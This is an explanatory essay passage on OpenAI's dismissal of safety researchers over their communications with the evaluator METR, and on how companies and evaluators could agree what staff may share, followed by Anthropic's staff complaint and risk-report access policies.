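Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring, and the three dismissed researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

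OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), but did not describe the breach. In OpenAI's favour, Korbak had written three weeks earlier that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. A company that wanted to silence critics might have acted sooner. But even if OpenAI's stated reason is true, the researchers may be right about the effect, because colleagues who don't know which message got Korbak fired may send METR fewer messages.

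In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, who had warned about its security, and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. It was also unclear what they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Rules against copying model weights rarely stop a researcher from warning that a model is dangerous, since the warning doesn't require a copy. Conflicts arise over test results, training methods and accounts of incidents, which can help a competitor but can also show that a company is hiding a risk. A company can agree in writing with an evaluator which of these details staff may share, and name someone outside the management line to settle doubtful cases quickly. If it later dismisses somebody for breaking the agreement, an independent reviewer can read the messages and report whether the person broke it, without publishing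 the secrets in them.

Anthropic promises to accept anonymous complaints from staff about breaches of its policy and to protect those who make them from retaliation. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This gives a spy fewer people to recruit, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a redaction hides something important. If executives choose the 200, they could leave out the colleagues most likely to object.
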